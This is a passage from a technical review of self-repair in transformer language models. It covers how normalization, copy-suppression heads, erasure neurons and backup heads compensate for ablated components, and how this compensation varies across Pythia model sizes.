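√(10² + 2 × 10 × 1 × 0.2 + 1²) = √105 ≈ 10.25

Zero ablation leaves a vector of length 10, so S/S′ is about 1.025. Resample ablation substitutes another output. If that output also has length 1 but is unrelated to the rest of the stream, the new total has length √101, or about 10.05, and S/S′ is about 1.02. Mild agreement between the original output and the rest of the stream is therefore enough to produce the ratio in the worked example.

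The example also shows why zero ablation shrinks the stream most reliably. Even an output at right angles to the rest of the stream adds a little length, which zero ablation removes. A resampled output usually restores that length, so the stream shrinks only if the original output was more closely aligned with the rest of the stream than its replacement is.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio S/S′ for head 2 in layer 11 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where this head's direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 for 90.66% of them under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

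Selecting these tokens probably strengthens the result. When a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components are likely to promote it too, so their outputs point in similar directions and removing one shortens the residual stream more. But even without this selection, Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating another head in the last layer of the same model shortened the residual stream by around 5%. The effect doesn't always depend on the type of ablation. For one head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, all three types changed the divisor by similar amounts.

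### The 30% estimate

Rushing and Nanda estimated how much normalization matters across whole models by splitting the repair of each head into changes in later heads, changes in later MLP layers, and a remainder that they attributed to the final normalization. The remainder was substantial in later layers. They report that normalization accounts for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average, across many layers.

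The 30% figure is a share of the head's direct effect, not of the repair. Suppose a head contributes 1 logit and the network restores 0.6 logits after its removal, including 0.3 logits through normalization. Normalization then accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair. Rushing and Nanda calculate the share of the direct effect, but elsewhere in the paper they describe 30% as a share of self-repair. Readers who take that description literally may underestimate how much of the repair is passive.

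The number also depends heavily on capping each token's percentage between 0 and 100. An average of 30% could mean that normalization restores 30% of the effect on every token, or that it restores more than the whole effect on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that something close to the second reading may be partly right, because normalization outweighs the direct effect on many tokens.

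It is hard to tell whether the selection of tokens raises or lowers the estimate. When a head's direct effect is large, the same amount of normalization repair is a smaller percentage of it, but ablating the head also tends to shrink the residual stream more, which increases the repair. The estimate is good evidence that normalization matters for late heads on the tokens where their direct effects are largest. It shouldn't be generalized to all text, or to models much larger than those in the study.

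### The 4.5% estimate

A later estimate by Ahmad and colleagues looks far lower. They report that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Their study covers four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but they checked this in only three (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B), using one later neuron and 50 pairs of true and false statements per model.

They altered one or two earlier neurons that contribute much of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true, then measured how much the later neuron's contribution changed. If only the divisor had changed, from S to S′, the later neuron's contribution would have been multiplied by S/S′. In Qwen2.5-7B, the later neuron contributed −2.86 logits on true statements before the intervention. At the strongest intervention, S/S′ was 0.89, which alone would have raised the contribution by about 0.31 logits. This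 is about 4.5% of the actual increase of 6.94 logits.

This was the largest share in any of their comparisons. When they kept the altered neurons within their natural range of activations, the share was never above 0.6%. In half the comparisons, the change in the divisor should have pushed the later neuron's contribution in the opposite direction from the one observed. At a strong enough dose, all three later neurons also went from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it. The change in the divisor can't explain that reversal, because it only multiplies a contribution by a positive number.

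The result is convincing for these neurons, but it doesn't revise the 30% estimate, mainly because the divisor acts on different quantities in the two analyses. Rushing and Nanda's repair comes mostly from amplifying the correct token's whole logit, whereas Ahmad and colleagues calculate only how much the divisor changes one neuron's contribution. In the worked example, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but changes a neuron's contribution of −0.5 by only 0.01. The share for a single neuron could therefore be tiny even if normalization did all the repair.

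The interventions differ too. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the earlier neurons' signal with the signal for the opposite verdict instead of deleting it. At high doses they used an exaggerated version of the opposite signal, which can lengthen the residual stream, and that is why the ratio in Qwen2.5-7B fell below 1. They accept that deletion normally shortens the stream and that researchers who delete components have to control for normalization. The percentages also have different denominators, since one is a share of the ablated head's direct effect and the other is a share of a later neuron's response.

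### States the model never meets

Rushing and Nanda think that other apparent repair may turn out to be as uninteresting as the normalization effect, which looked like repair until someone worked out the arithmetic. An ablation can give a network a combination of internal activations that no input text would produce. The network was never trained to behave sensibly in such a state, so what later components do there may reveal little about their function on ordinary text.

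How far this applies depends on the ablation. McGrath and colleagues regard zeros as typically outside the range of values that occurred in a network's training, unless that training included randomly skipping layers, and consider resampling the most principled choice. But even an output that the component produced on other text can be unnatural in its new setting. If a head's output from a sentence about baseball replaces its output in a sentence about Mary and John, each part of the network is in a familiar state, but the combination may never otherwise occur.

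Work on other interventions suggests that the concern is realistic. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compares natural activations with those produced by three common methods: adding an average difference vector, substituting a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds activations from a learned set of features), and swapping a learned part of the activation between prompts. All three moved the activations further from natural ones than natural samples lie from each other, sometimes while the model still behaved accurately. The comparison did not include removing attention heads, so it is only indirect evidence about self-repair.

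Unnatural activations are not always misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies the harmful cases, which it calls pernicious divergence. To create known examples, the researchers gave a pretrained model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. Earlier work had raised the similar possibility that an intervention can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, though researchers dispute how common this is.

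A backup head could be such a pathway, active only because an ablation has put the network in an unusual state. This seems unlikely for the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, because they also move names on other text when nothing has been ablated.

### What normalization leaves unexplained

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for only a minority of self-repair, and they do not claim that all of it is a by-product. Other studies also indicate that normalization alone can't explain it. For example, the 70% estimate for the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B excludes the change in the normalization divisor.

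Gupta and colleagues measured normalization as a separate term while zero-ablating growing numbers of heads in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads removed, the network restored 0.97 logits, and normalization supplied about 0.14 of that. Its contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits and became slightly negative after they removed more than about 140 heads. In their Pythia models, it supplied roughly 3% to 18% of the repair. These shares are probably lower than they would be for centred logits, because the score was a logit difference. Still, most of the repair clearly came from changes in later heads and MLP layers.

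Those changes could still be partly passive, because these models also normalize the residual stream before each layer reads it. Removing a large output magnifies everything else that later heads and MLP layers receive, so their outputs may change too. Rushing and Nanda would count such a change as a response by those components, as would Gupta and colleagues, because their normalization terms cover only the final normalization. The 30% figure is therefore an estimate of only one by-product of ablation, and the total could be higher.

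One way to test the broader argument is to damage heads without deleting them. Gupta and colleagues did this in Pythia-410M by quantizing the weights of selected heads to 4 bits, which stores them at lower precision. They deliberately used a poor rounding method so that the damage would be large. When they quantized ten heads, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's score fell by only 0.54, a repair fraction of about 68%.

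The quantized heads' outputs still depended on the prompt, so the compensation can't be an artefact of replacing a head's output with zeros or with output from unrelated text. However, the model wasn't trained with badly rounded weights either, and the experiment covers only one small model on one task. The experiment weakens the claim that repair is mostly a by-product of ablation but doesn't rule it out.

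Rushing and Nanda trace some of the remaining repair to individual neurons in later MLP layers, many of which erase less after the ablation.

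## The view that later components stop opposing the answer

Some later components lower the score of the answer the model is about to give. If ablating an earlier component weakens this effect, the score rises, and the rise counts as repair even though no component has taken over the ablated one's function. The late MLP layers of Chinchilla 7B responded this way, as did many of the neurons that Rushing and Nanda traced. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general. In their view, the later components were already opposing the answer before the ablation, which reduces that opposition.

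### The arithmetic of release

Suppose one head adds 1 to the correct word's logit, a later neuron cancels 0.7 of that, and everything else adds 5. The logit is 5.3. Removing the head leaves the neuron with nothing to cancel, so the logit falls only to 5.0. The 0.7 logits counted as self-repair are the part of the head's contribution that the neuron was already cancelling in the intact model. If this is what happens, the 0.3 drop accurately measures the head's net effect, and the model need not contain a backup for the head.

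The neuron's response is proportional to how much of the head's output is removed. If a researcher halves the output instead of removing it, the neuron subtracts 0.35 and the logit is 5.15, halfway between the other two values. Release cannot exceed the 0.7 that the neuron was subtracting. If the neuron added 0.2 to the logit after the ablation, its contribution would have changed by 0.9, of which 0.7 would be release and 0.2 new support.

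### Copy-suppression heads

The best-understood components of this kind are attention heads such as 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, which lowers the correct name's score on IOI sentences. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains this as part of the head's general role in suppressing copying. The head lowers a word's score when earlier layers favour that word and it has already appeared in the text.

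On an IOI prompt, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream at the last word. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier occurrence of "Mary" because it best matches this provisional prediction, and writes a vector that lowers the logit of the word it attends to. This requires only a predicted word and an earlier copy of it, not information about who gave a drink to whom.

Without the name movers, a copy-suppression head has no clear prediction to match. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' contribution to these heads' input with a neutral baseline, the heads attended about equally to the two names. The heads may still be as active as before, but they lower the scores of "Mary" and "John" by similar amounts, so they barely affect the logit difference and no longer oppose the answer.

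McDougall and colleagues argue that copy suppression improves the model's calibration on ordinary text by reducing overconfident copying. If so, the head is useful in the intact model, and the repair is a side effect. We then don't need to explain why training would reward protection against missing heads, which was the puzzle behind the natural dropout conjecture.

McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on IOI sentences to copy suppression and conclude that self-repair has several mechanisms. Gupta and colleagues found a similar share in GPT-2 XL. After they removed ten retrieval heads (heads that attend to the correct name and raise its logit), the copy-suppression heads subtracted 0.32 fewer logits, which accounts for about a third of the 0.97 logits of repair. These heads subtracted only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so even if they had stopped entirely, more than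 half of the repair would have remained unexplained.

Gupta and colleagues look for copy-suppression heads in a model's weights, without running any prompts. They apply two tests to each head, using a random sample of 2,048 tokens. A head passes the first test on a token if attending to that token would lower its logit more than almost any other token's logit. It passes the second if predicting the token would direct the head's attention to the same token in the text. One head in Pythia-410M and two in Pythia-12B pass each test on at least half the tokens, so copy suppression also occurs outside GPT-2. The amount of suppression that can be released differs greatly between model sizes.

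### Erasure neurons

Each neuron in an MLP layer multiplies a fixed output vector by an activation that depends on the residual stream. If that vector points away from the correct word, the neuron lowers the word's logit whenever it is active. If the neuron is active partly because of an earlier head's output, removing that head makes it less active, so it lowers the logit less. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

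They found that a few neurons accounted for a noticeable part of the repair on any one prompt. For one head in Llama-7B, the top neuron repaired 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons did this on different prompts, so the model has no fixed group of repair neurons for the head. This may be one reason repair varied so much from token to token.

The figure for the top neuron is probably weaker evidence than it looks. Each later layer of Llama-7B has thousands of neurons, and an ablation disturbs many of them, so the largest helpful change would be well above zero even if all the changes were random. Choosing the neurons on one set of prompts and measuring their repair on another would give stronger evidence.

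### Weakening the signal by degrees

An ablation compares only two states, with and without the earlier signal, so it can't show whether a component responds in proportion to how much of the signal is lost or switches on when the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps.

They asked their four models, all instruction-tuned, whether statements were true or false. They took true statements from the file of known facts that Meng and colleagues released, and made a false partner for each by substituting another answer of the same type. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

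In each model, one or two neurons carried a large part of the verdict. When Ahmad and colleagues gave these core neurons the activations they had on the partner statement, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verdicts shrank by 53% to 57%. They then set the core neurons to a series of intermediate and exaggerated values and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right verdict. Most of the units were single MLP neurons, and the rest were smaller parts of attention heads or MLP layers. For values within the natural range, they describe the contribution with a straight line:

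E(λ) = own + γλ

- λ is the dose of the core neurons' signal, from +1 in the intact model through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (the partner statement's signal).
- E(λ) is the later unit's contribution at that dose. To measure it, Ahmad and colleagues replace the unit's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where the core neurons receive the mirrored dose, and record how far the right verdict's lead falls. A positive value means that the unit supports the right verdict.
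- own is the unit's contribution at dose 0, which comes from information that reaches it by other routes. It can differ between true and false statements.
- γ is the change in the contribution for each unit of dose. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the unit passes the signal on, and they call it a relay.

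E is a total effect, not the direct contribution that goes into D.

The strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B is a neuron in layer 27 with an own value of about −1.79 and a γ of about −1.16. The line puts its contribution at −2.95 logits in the intact model, −1.79 with no signal and −0.63 with the signal reversed. The measured contributions were about −2.87 in the intact model and −0.50 with the signal reversed. Without the signal, the neuron would still oppose the right verdict, but by a little over 1 logit less.

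Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed significance. Most of the same responses also appeared in the models before instruction tuning, so instruction tuning did not create them.

Units whose input weights were better aligned with the core neurons' output tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This suggests that the coupling is part of the trained network and not a product of the intervention. However, alignment predicted the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope, and it does not distinguish counterweights from relays.

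### Why a straight line counts against a switch

Two later neurons might each contribute nothing in the intact model and 0.8 logits when the signal is completely removed. The first responds in proportion to the loss, so it contributes 0.4 logits when half the signal is removed. The second turns on only when three quarters of the signal is gone, so it contributes nothing when half is removed. An ordinary ablation, which removes the whole signal, gives the same result for both neurons, but removing half the signal shows the difference.

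Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral-7B) and 91% (Llama-3-8B) of the variance in the new results, with a typical error of 9% of a unit's full range. Most of these units therefore already respond to a modest loss of the signal, as a component that constantly opposes the signal would, rather than staying at their resting value until the signal is nearly gone and then jumping.

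The evidence that the response is smooth is stronger than the evidence that it is linear. A curve through the same three points predicted the new results with about a sixth of the line's squared error, though the curvature was small. The lines also describe averages over hundreds of statements. A neuron that switched abruptly, at a threshold that varied between statements, could still have an average response that looked close to a straight line. Testing this would require checking the shape of the response on individual statements.

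At least one large unit fits poorly. A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B opposed the right verdict by about 2 logits in the intact model and still opposed it by about 1.5 after a full reversal of the signal. When the core neurons received a dose of −3, it supported the right verdict by about 0.2. A line fitted to its output predicted the held-out doses no better than a constant. The sharp change happened outside the core neurons' natural range, so it may not matter for normal behaviour, but it looks more like a threshold than a fixed slope.

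Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component with almost no coupling in the intact model could activate only under ablation. Their experiments do not rule this out.

### Where opponents begin to support the answer

Many of the counterweights eventually cross zero and support the right verdict, but the doses at which they cross suggest that this is not a takeover. Ahmad and colleagues feature one counterweight per model. The ones in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B crossed at doses of about −0.4 and −0.5, the one in Mistral-7B at about −0.9, and the one in Qwen2.5-7B at about −1.3. All four still opposed the right verdict when the signal was merely absent.

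The opposing neurons crossed to supporting the right verdict only when the core neurons were promoting the wrong one. A neuron that always opposes what the core neurons write will support the right verdict in that case, even though its behavior hasn't changed. Of all the units with reliable slopes, including relays, 21 crossed within the natural range and 32 crossed only beyond full reversal. Those that crossed before the signal was gone had slopes of at most 0.03 in magnitude, so they have little effect.

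Ordinary ablations can produce negative doses by accident. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that mean ablation would give two name movers in GPT-2 Small, and the median for each was close to 0. But for head 9.6, the doses for 40% of the prompt pairs fell outside the range from −1 to +1. On some of these prompts, a component that opposes the answer could appear to start supporting it. This may be why head 10.7 began to raise the correct name's score after Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, though nobody has checked.

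### What the choice of units leaves out

Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 units because their outputs strongly promoted or suppressed words such as "true", "false" or "wrong". They fixed the list before running any doses, which protects against choosing units that happened to fit the results. But the list provides little evidence about components without such readable outputs, and they acknowledge that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is specific to it.

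It is also unclear how much of the total repair these units supply. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the compensating units restored 6% to 11% of the lead that the intervention erased. Before instruction tuning, they restored 11% to 27%. These percentages are shares of the erased lead, so they aren't directly comparable with repair fractions based on D. In Llama-3-8B the effects were tiny. Its featured counterweight went from −0.10 to +0.25 logits across the whole series of doses, whereas the full verdict was worth 7.8 logits.

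These results come from one task, measured at one token. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the equation on IOI sentences in GPT-2 Small, using components that other researchers had already chosen. They varied the signal of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 over 300 pairs of prompts and measured ten heads in the two later layers. Seven of the heads fitted the equation, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by head 11.2 at −0.13.

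The response of head 11.10, the other head that lowers the correct name's score, did not fit a straight line at first because it depended largely on head 10.7, which was also changing. When Ahmad and colleagues varied head 10.7 together with the name movers, the response of head 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. The other two heads that didn't fit hardly responded. The count of seven is somewhat fragile, because two of the heads lose significance if the fit leaves out the intact model.

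### Opposing the signal and opposing the answer

The seven negative slopes do not by themselves establish release. A negative slope means that a head contributes more when the name movers' signal weakens, but the head need not have been lowering the correct name's score beforehand. For example, head 10.0 is one of the seven, but it is also an original name mover, and those heads raise that score in the intact model.

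Ahmad and colleagues class five of the others as backup name movers. Such a head has a negative slope by definition if its response is roughly proportional. These heads were already known to compensate, so finding that they are "counterweights" in this sense adds only that they do so gradually.

The true/false task includes similar cases. One part of an attention head in layer 22 of Mistral-7B has an own value of +0.30 and a γ of −0.08. By the equation, it supports the right verdict by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 once the core neurons' signal is removed. It is a counterweight, but it did not oppose the answer even before the ablation.

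Ahmad and colleagues show that several large neurons oppose the right verdict and oppose it less as the core signal weakens, which is release in the plain sense. They also show that a wider set of components has a standing negative response to an earlier signal, whether or not those components oppose the answer. This wider finding is compatible with later components contributing more after an ablation. It is mainly evidence against the idea that they stay inactive until the model is damaged.

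### Cutting only the direct input

A backup head with a standing response to the retrieval heads might read their output directly or respond to something else that changes when they are removed. Gupta and colleagues tested this in the Pythia models with a path cut, which removes the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads while the rest of the model still receives it.

The backup heads contributed more after a full ablation, but after the path cut their contributions stayed about the same or fell slightly. The copy-suppression heads did respond to the path cut, by lowering the correct name's score less. Gupta and colleagues conclude that copy suppression depends on the direct signal from the retrieval heads, while the backup heads respond to changes in the wider computation.

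They had chosen the backup heads for their response to full ablation on an earlier set of prompts, so a response to it here was expected. But the heads responded little to the cut. This makes the simplest release account unlikely for these heads, since a head that read the retrieval heads' output and opposed it in proportion should have responded to either intervention.

The result doesn't contradict Ahmad and colleagues' equation, because their γ includes effects that pass through other components. Some intermediate head or MLP layer could read the retrieval heads' output and write a second signal that suppresses the backup heads. Full ablation would remove that second signal, but the path cut would leave it in place. Such a signal would resemble the completion signal that Rushing and Nanda proposed, although the experiment doesn't identify a component that writes it.

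The weights of GPT-2 Small suggest a more direct route. Among the ten IOI heads, slopes were larger where the name movers' output aligned better with the weights that determine what a head attends to (rank correlation 0.82). But ten heads is a small sample, and the correlation shows only that a direct connection is available, not that the backup heads' response depends on it. Cutting that path in GPT-2 Small would be a better test. The two models may also work differently.

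### Recruited or released

Several of the main observations fit both accounts. Whether later components take over the lost work or stop opposing the answer, the score would fall by less than the deficit, and the compensation could grow with the size of the loss, as it did in Chinchilla 7B. A gradual response to a weakening signal doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because the simple model of iterative inference also predicts that later layers contribute more in proportion to the remaining gap.

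The most useful evidence for telling release from takeover is whether the later component was already lowering the answer's score before the ablation. By this standard, the copy-suppression heads, the erasure neurons and the late MLP layers of Chinchilla 7B are good examples of release. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small are better examples of takeover, since some went from slight to main contributors. Attention layer 20 in Chinchilla 7B is probably also an example of takeover.

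Summary figures often don't separate release from takeover. In GPT-2 XL, for example, Gupta and colleagues attribute 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair to a backup response, which they calculate as the net change across all heads and MLP layers that they neither removed nor classed as copy-suppressing. This total would increase if a head began copying names, but also if an MLP neuron erased less. The 0.51 logits therefore don't measure takeover alone, and release probably accounts for more than the third of the repair attributed to copy suppression.

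For the backup name movers, the two descriptions may apply to the same event. If the name movers normally suppress these heads, as Rushing and Nanda's experiments suggest, removing the name movers ends the suppression, and the backup heads then do the name movers' work. Ahmad and colleagues emphasize the suppression before the removal, while Wang and colleagues emphasize the work the backup heads do afterward.

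The two kinds of response can also substitute for each other. When Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads with a direct contribution of 0.795 logits from Pythia-1B, the answer's score rose to 0.226 above its original level. The copy-suppression heads did not reduce their opposition to the answer, but other attention heads raised their combined contribution by 1.106 logits. On the earlier prompts, a single head supplied at least 90% of the helpful changes.

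Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding that head at its original output, and the score still finished 0.125 above its original level. The score fell only when they also held the copy-suppression heads at their original outputs. It then fell by 0.815 logits, slightly more than the full deficit. The backup head probably restores the prediction of the correct name in the ordinary ablation, which gives the copy-suppression heads as much to suppress as before. With the backup head fixed, the prediction would stay weak and their suppression would fall. The near-zero release in the ordinary ablation therefore did not mean that these heads were unable to compensate.

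## Whether compensation grows with model size

One might expect larger language models to compensate better for a missing component, because they have more layers and attention heads. More heads run after any given head, and more of them can have overlapping abilities. The iterative inference hypothesis also predicts this. If each later layer closes a fifth of the remaining gap, five later layers repair about 67% of a loss and ten repair about 89%.

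The best evidence so far contradicts the expectation that compensation grows with model size. Gupta and colleagues removed about the same amount of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, fully made up for the loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, restored only about a third of it. However, the decline between them isn't smooth, and it was measured on a single task.

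### Earlier comparisons between models

Rushing and Nanda plotted self-repair for models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama-7B and found it across sizes and families. They don't report a trend with size, and their plots are poorly suited to finding one because they show each head's repair in logits, not as a fraction of the logits lost when the head is ablated. The same repair in logits can be a different fraction in different models.

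Different organizations also trained the models on different data. If heads in Llama-7B received less repair than heads in GPT-2 Small, the cause could be the models' size, training data or architecture, or the particular heads.

### Removing the same amount from every model

Gupta and colleagues chose the Pythia models because EleutherAI, a research group, trained every size on the same text in the same order. Each of the six models gives the correct name the higher logit on at least 99% of IOI prompts, and their average logit differences range from 3.95 to 5.05. Differences in repair are therefore not caused by the small models failing at the task.

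The next step was to find the retrieval heads in each model. On each prompt, a head scored half a point if its strongest attention from the last word fell on the correct name and the model's top prediction was that name. It scored another half point if its strongest attention from the second mention of the repeated name fell on the first mention. Heads that averaged at least 0.1 counted as retrieval heads. At every model size, between a fifth and just over a quarter of all heads passed this lenient threshold, from 27 in the 1B model to 389 in the 12B model.

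Gupta and colleagues ranked these heads by direct contribution, leaving out any copy-suppression heads. They zeroed heads from the top of the ranking until the combined loss was about 0.86 logits on 1,000 exploratory prompts. If zeroing whole heads did not bring the loss within 10% of this target, they scaled down the last head's output instead of removing it. They applied the same ablations to 2,000 new prompts, where the deficit ranged from 0.756 to 0.888 logits.

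### The sum for six models

The study splits self-repair into three terms:

D − H = R + B + N

- R is the release of copy suppression, the amount by which the copy-suppression heads lower the answer's score less than before.
- B is the backup response, the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers that remain. It includes retrieval heads that escaped the ablation.
- N is the effect of the change in the final normalization.

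Positive terms offset the loss, and negative terms add to it. In the 410M model, the copy-suppression heads released 0.583 logits. Other attention heads added 0.171 and MLP layers subtracted 0.010, so B was 0.161. Normalization added 0.120. The three terms sum to 0.864, slightly more than the deficit of 0.797.

In the 12B model, the deficit was 0.851 logits. Repair totaled 0.269 logits (R = 0.076, B = 0.144, N = 0.049), leaving about 0.58 logits of harm.

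The table gives the same measurements for all six models, in logits. The last column divides D − H by D.

| Model | D | H | R | B, attention heads | B, MLP layers | N | Repair fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | 104% |
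| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 32% |

The repair fractions look more like a step than a steady decline. The three smallest models restored the whole loss or more. The fraction dropped to 46% at 2.8B and 32% at both 6.9B and 12B. The larger models also had larger deficits, but the difference was at most 17%, which is too small to explain the drop.

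The 1B model had the highest repair fraction of the six models, even though it has the fewest layers and heads. This result fits especially poorly with the view that more layers and heads mean more repair. EleutherAI built the 1B model with 16 layers of 8 heads, or 128 heads in total. The 410M model has 384 heads in 24 layers, and the 12B model has 1,440 in 36 layers.

The number of attention heads also jumps, from 384 at 1.4B to 1,024 at 2.8B, where the repair fraction drops. The drop could depend more on how a model divides its attention among heads than on its parameter count. Testing this would require models of the same size with different numbers of heads.

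### Less suppression to release

Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the decline to standing suppression, the amount by which copy-suppression heads lower the answer's score in the intact model. It was about 1.1 logits (25% of the intact logit difference) at 410M parameters and 0.2 logits (5%) at 12B. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, it was about 9%.

Even if the copy-suppression heads in the 12B model had stopped lowering the answer's score altogether, this would have restored less than a quarter of the 0.851-logit deficit. The same change in the 410M model could have restored that model's entire deficit.

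This explains the contrast between the smallest and largest models better than it explains the results for the sizes in between. Release offset 73% of the deficit at 410M but essentially none of it at 1B and 1.4B, though both of those models still repaired the full deficit. The backup head at 1B probably kept the suppression going. Something similar may have happened at 1.4B, where the other attention heads made up 0.754 logits of the 0.756-logit deficit.

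To explain why suppression is weaker in larger models, Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that reads a provisional prediction from the residual stream after each layer. The average logit difference peaked in an intermediate layer in the four smaller models, but at the output in the 6.9B and 12B models. They suggest that smaller models overshoot and rely on later suppression to correct the excess, while larger models need less correction.

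Their results from different stages of training give this hypothesis some support. They examined ten checkpoints each of the 410M, 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models and found that the overshoot and standing suppression broadly developed together. In some periods both grew, and in some cases both stayed weak. But they did not intervene on the training, so the pattern does not establish that suppression develops to correct the overshoot.

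The overshoot also depends on which score is used. When Gupta and colleagues compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens, rather than with the wrong name, the average score peaked at the output in all six models. Part of the apparent fall in the original analysis comes from the logit lens normalizing each layer separately, so copy suppression can't account for all of it. The overshoot disappears between 2.8B and 6.9B, but most of the drop in repair comes earlier, between 1.4B and 2.8B.

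Weak standing suppression is probably not a general property of models with 7 billion parameters or more, because Ahmad and colleagues found neurons opposing the right verdict in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their results don't contradict the Pythia measurements, since they come from a different task and mostly concern neurons, not attention heads.

### A smaller net response from more heads

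Most of the drop between 1.4B and 2.8B came from the attention heads outside the ablated and copy-suppression groups, whose net response fell from 0.754 to 0.093 logits. The other terms rose by a combined 0.290 logits, partly offsetting this. The amount left to repair after release was similar from 1B upward, at 0.72 to 0.84 logits, so having less to restore does not explain the smaller response.

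A small net response could mean that few heads respond, or that many respond and their changes cancel. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran the test described earlier for Pythia-1B on all six models, fixing the helpful heads' outputs at the last word to their original values. The helpful heads were the smallest group in each model that supplied 90% of the positive attention response on the exploratory prompts. In another condition, they also fixed the copy-suppression heads.

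| Model | Heads held | Net attention response | Extra harm from holding them | Total harm with copy-suppression heads also held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | 0.171 | 0.145 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 1 | 1.106 | 0.101 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 14 | 0.754 | 0.381 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.093 | 0.840 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.068 | 0.114 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.071 | 0.297 | 1.018 |

At 12B, holding 34 heads fixed added about 0.30 logits of harm (95% interval 0.23 to 0.37), although the net response of all eligible heads was only 0.07. The larger models therefore still had heads that reduced the harm, and net repair can shrink even while many heads continue to respond.

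Cancellation would explain the difference. If the 34 heads added 0.30 logits and the remaining heads subtracted 0.23, the net response would be 0.07, but blocking the 34 would remove the full 0.30. Gupta and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. The two numbers can also differ because later components respond to the heads that were held fixed, so the extra harm includes more than those heads' own contributions.

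Much of the rise from one head to 34 reflects how many heads each model has. The 34 heads are about 2.4% of all heads in the 12B model, and the nine at 410M are about 2.3%. The share lies between 1.9% and 3.6% at every size except 1B, where a single head is 0.8% of the total. The 1B model therefore looks like an exception to the pattern rather than the start of it.

The last column of the table suggests another reason for the drop at 2.8B. With both groups of heads held fixed, the harm at 2.8B was 1.770 logits, twice the deficit, while in the three smaller models it was close to the deficit or below it. Removing the retrieval heads at 2.8B must also have damaged computations that depended on their output. The net repair fraction may therefore be low mainly because the ablation did more indirect damage, not because the network responded less.

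The difference between this column and the ordinary harm roughly measures how much harm the two groups of heads prevented together. It is 0.80 logits at 410M, 1.04 at 1B, 0.49 at 1.4B, 1.29 at 2.8B, 0.34 at 6.9B and 0.44 at 12B. By this measure, the two largest models still compensated least, but the 2.8B model compensated most and there is no longer a step after 1.4B.

Some of the extra harm may arise because holding a head at its original output creates a combination of activations that the model would not normally produce. The 1.4B model's deficit is also slightly too low, at 0.707 instead of 0.756, because one of its retrieval heads had only been scaled down and so still reacted to the held heads.

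### Matching the number of heads

In an easier experiment, Gupta and colleagues also removed the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads from each of the six models. The repair fraction was about 80% at 410M parameters and 29% at 12B, but the deficits ranged from about 1.3 to 3.7 logits across models.

Removing ten heads from each model can make two models look different even if they compensate equally well. Suppose each model can restore at most 0.8 logits. If the ten heads contribute 1.3 logits in one model and 3.7 in the other, the repair fractions are 62% and 22%. If the experimenter instead removed 0.8 logits from each, both fractions would be 100%.

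Such a limit appeared in the 410M model. As Gupta and colleagues removed its first ten retrieval heads one at a time, the remaining suppression fell almost to zero, so removing more heads could release hardly any more. This is probably one reason the model restored 80% of the loss from removing ten heads but more than 100% of a smaller loss.

The difference between the 410M and 12B models doesn't depend on one particular amount of damage. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the 410M model restored about 0.55 logits (110%) and the 12B model about 0.12 (24%), as estimated by interpolating between ablations on the exploratory prompts. The contrast was much the same at a deficit of about 0.8 logits.

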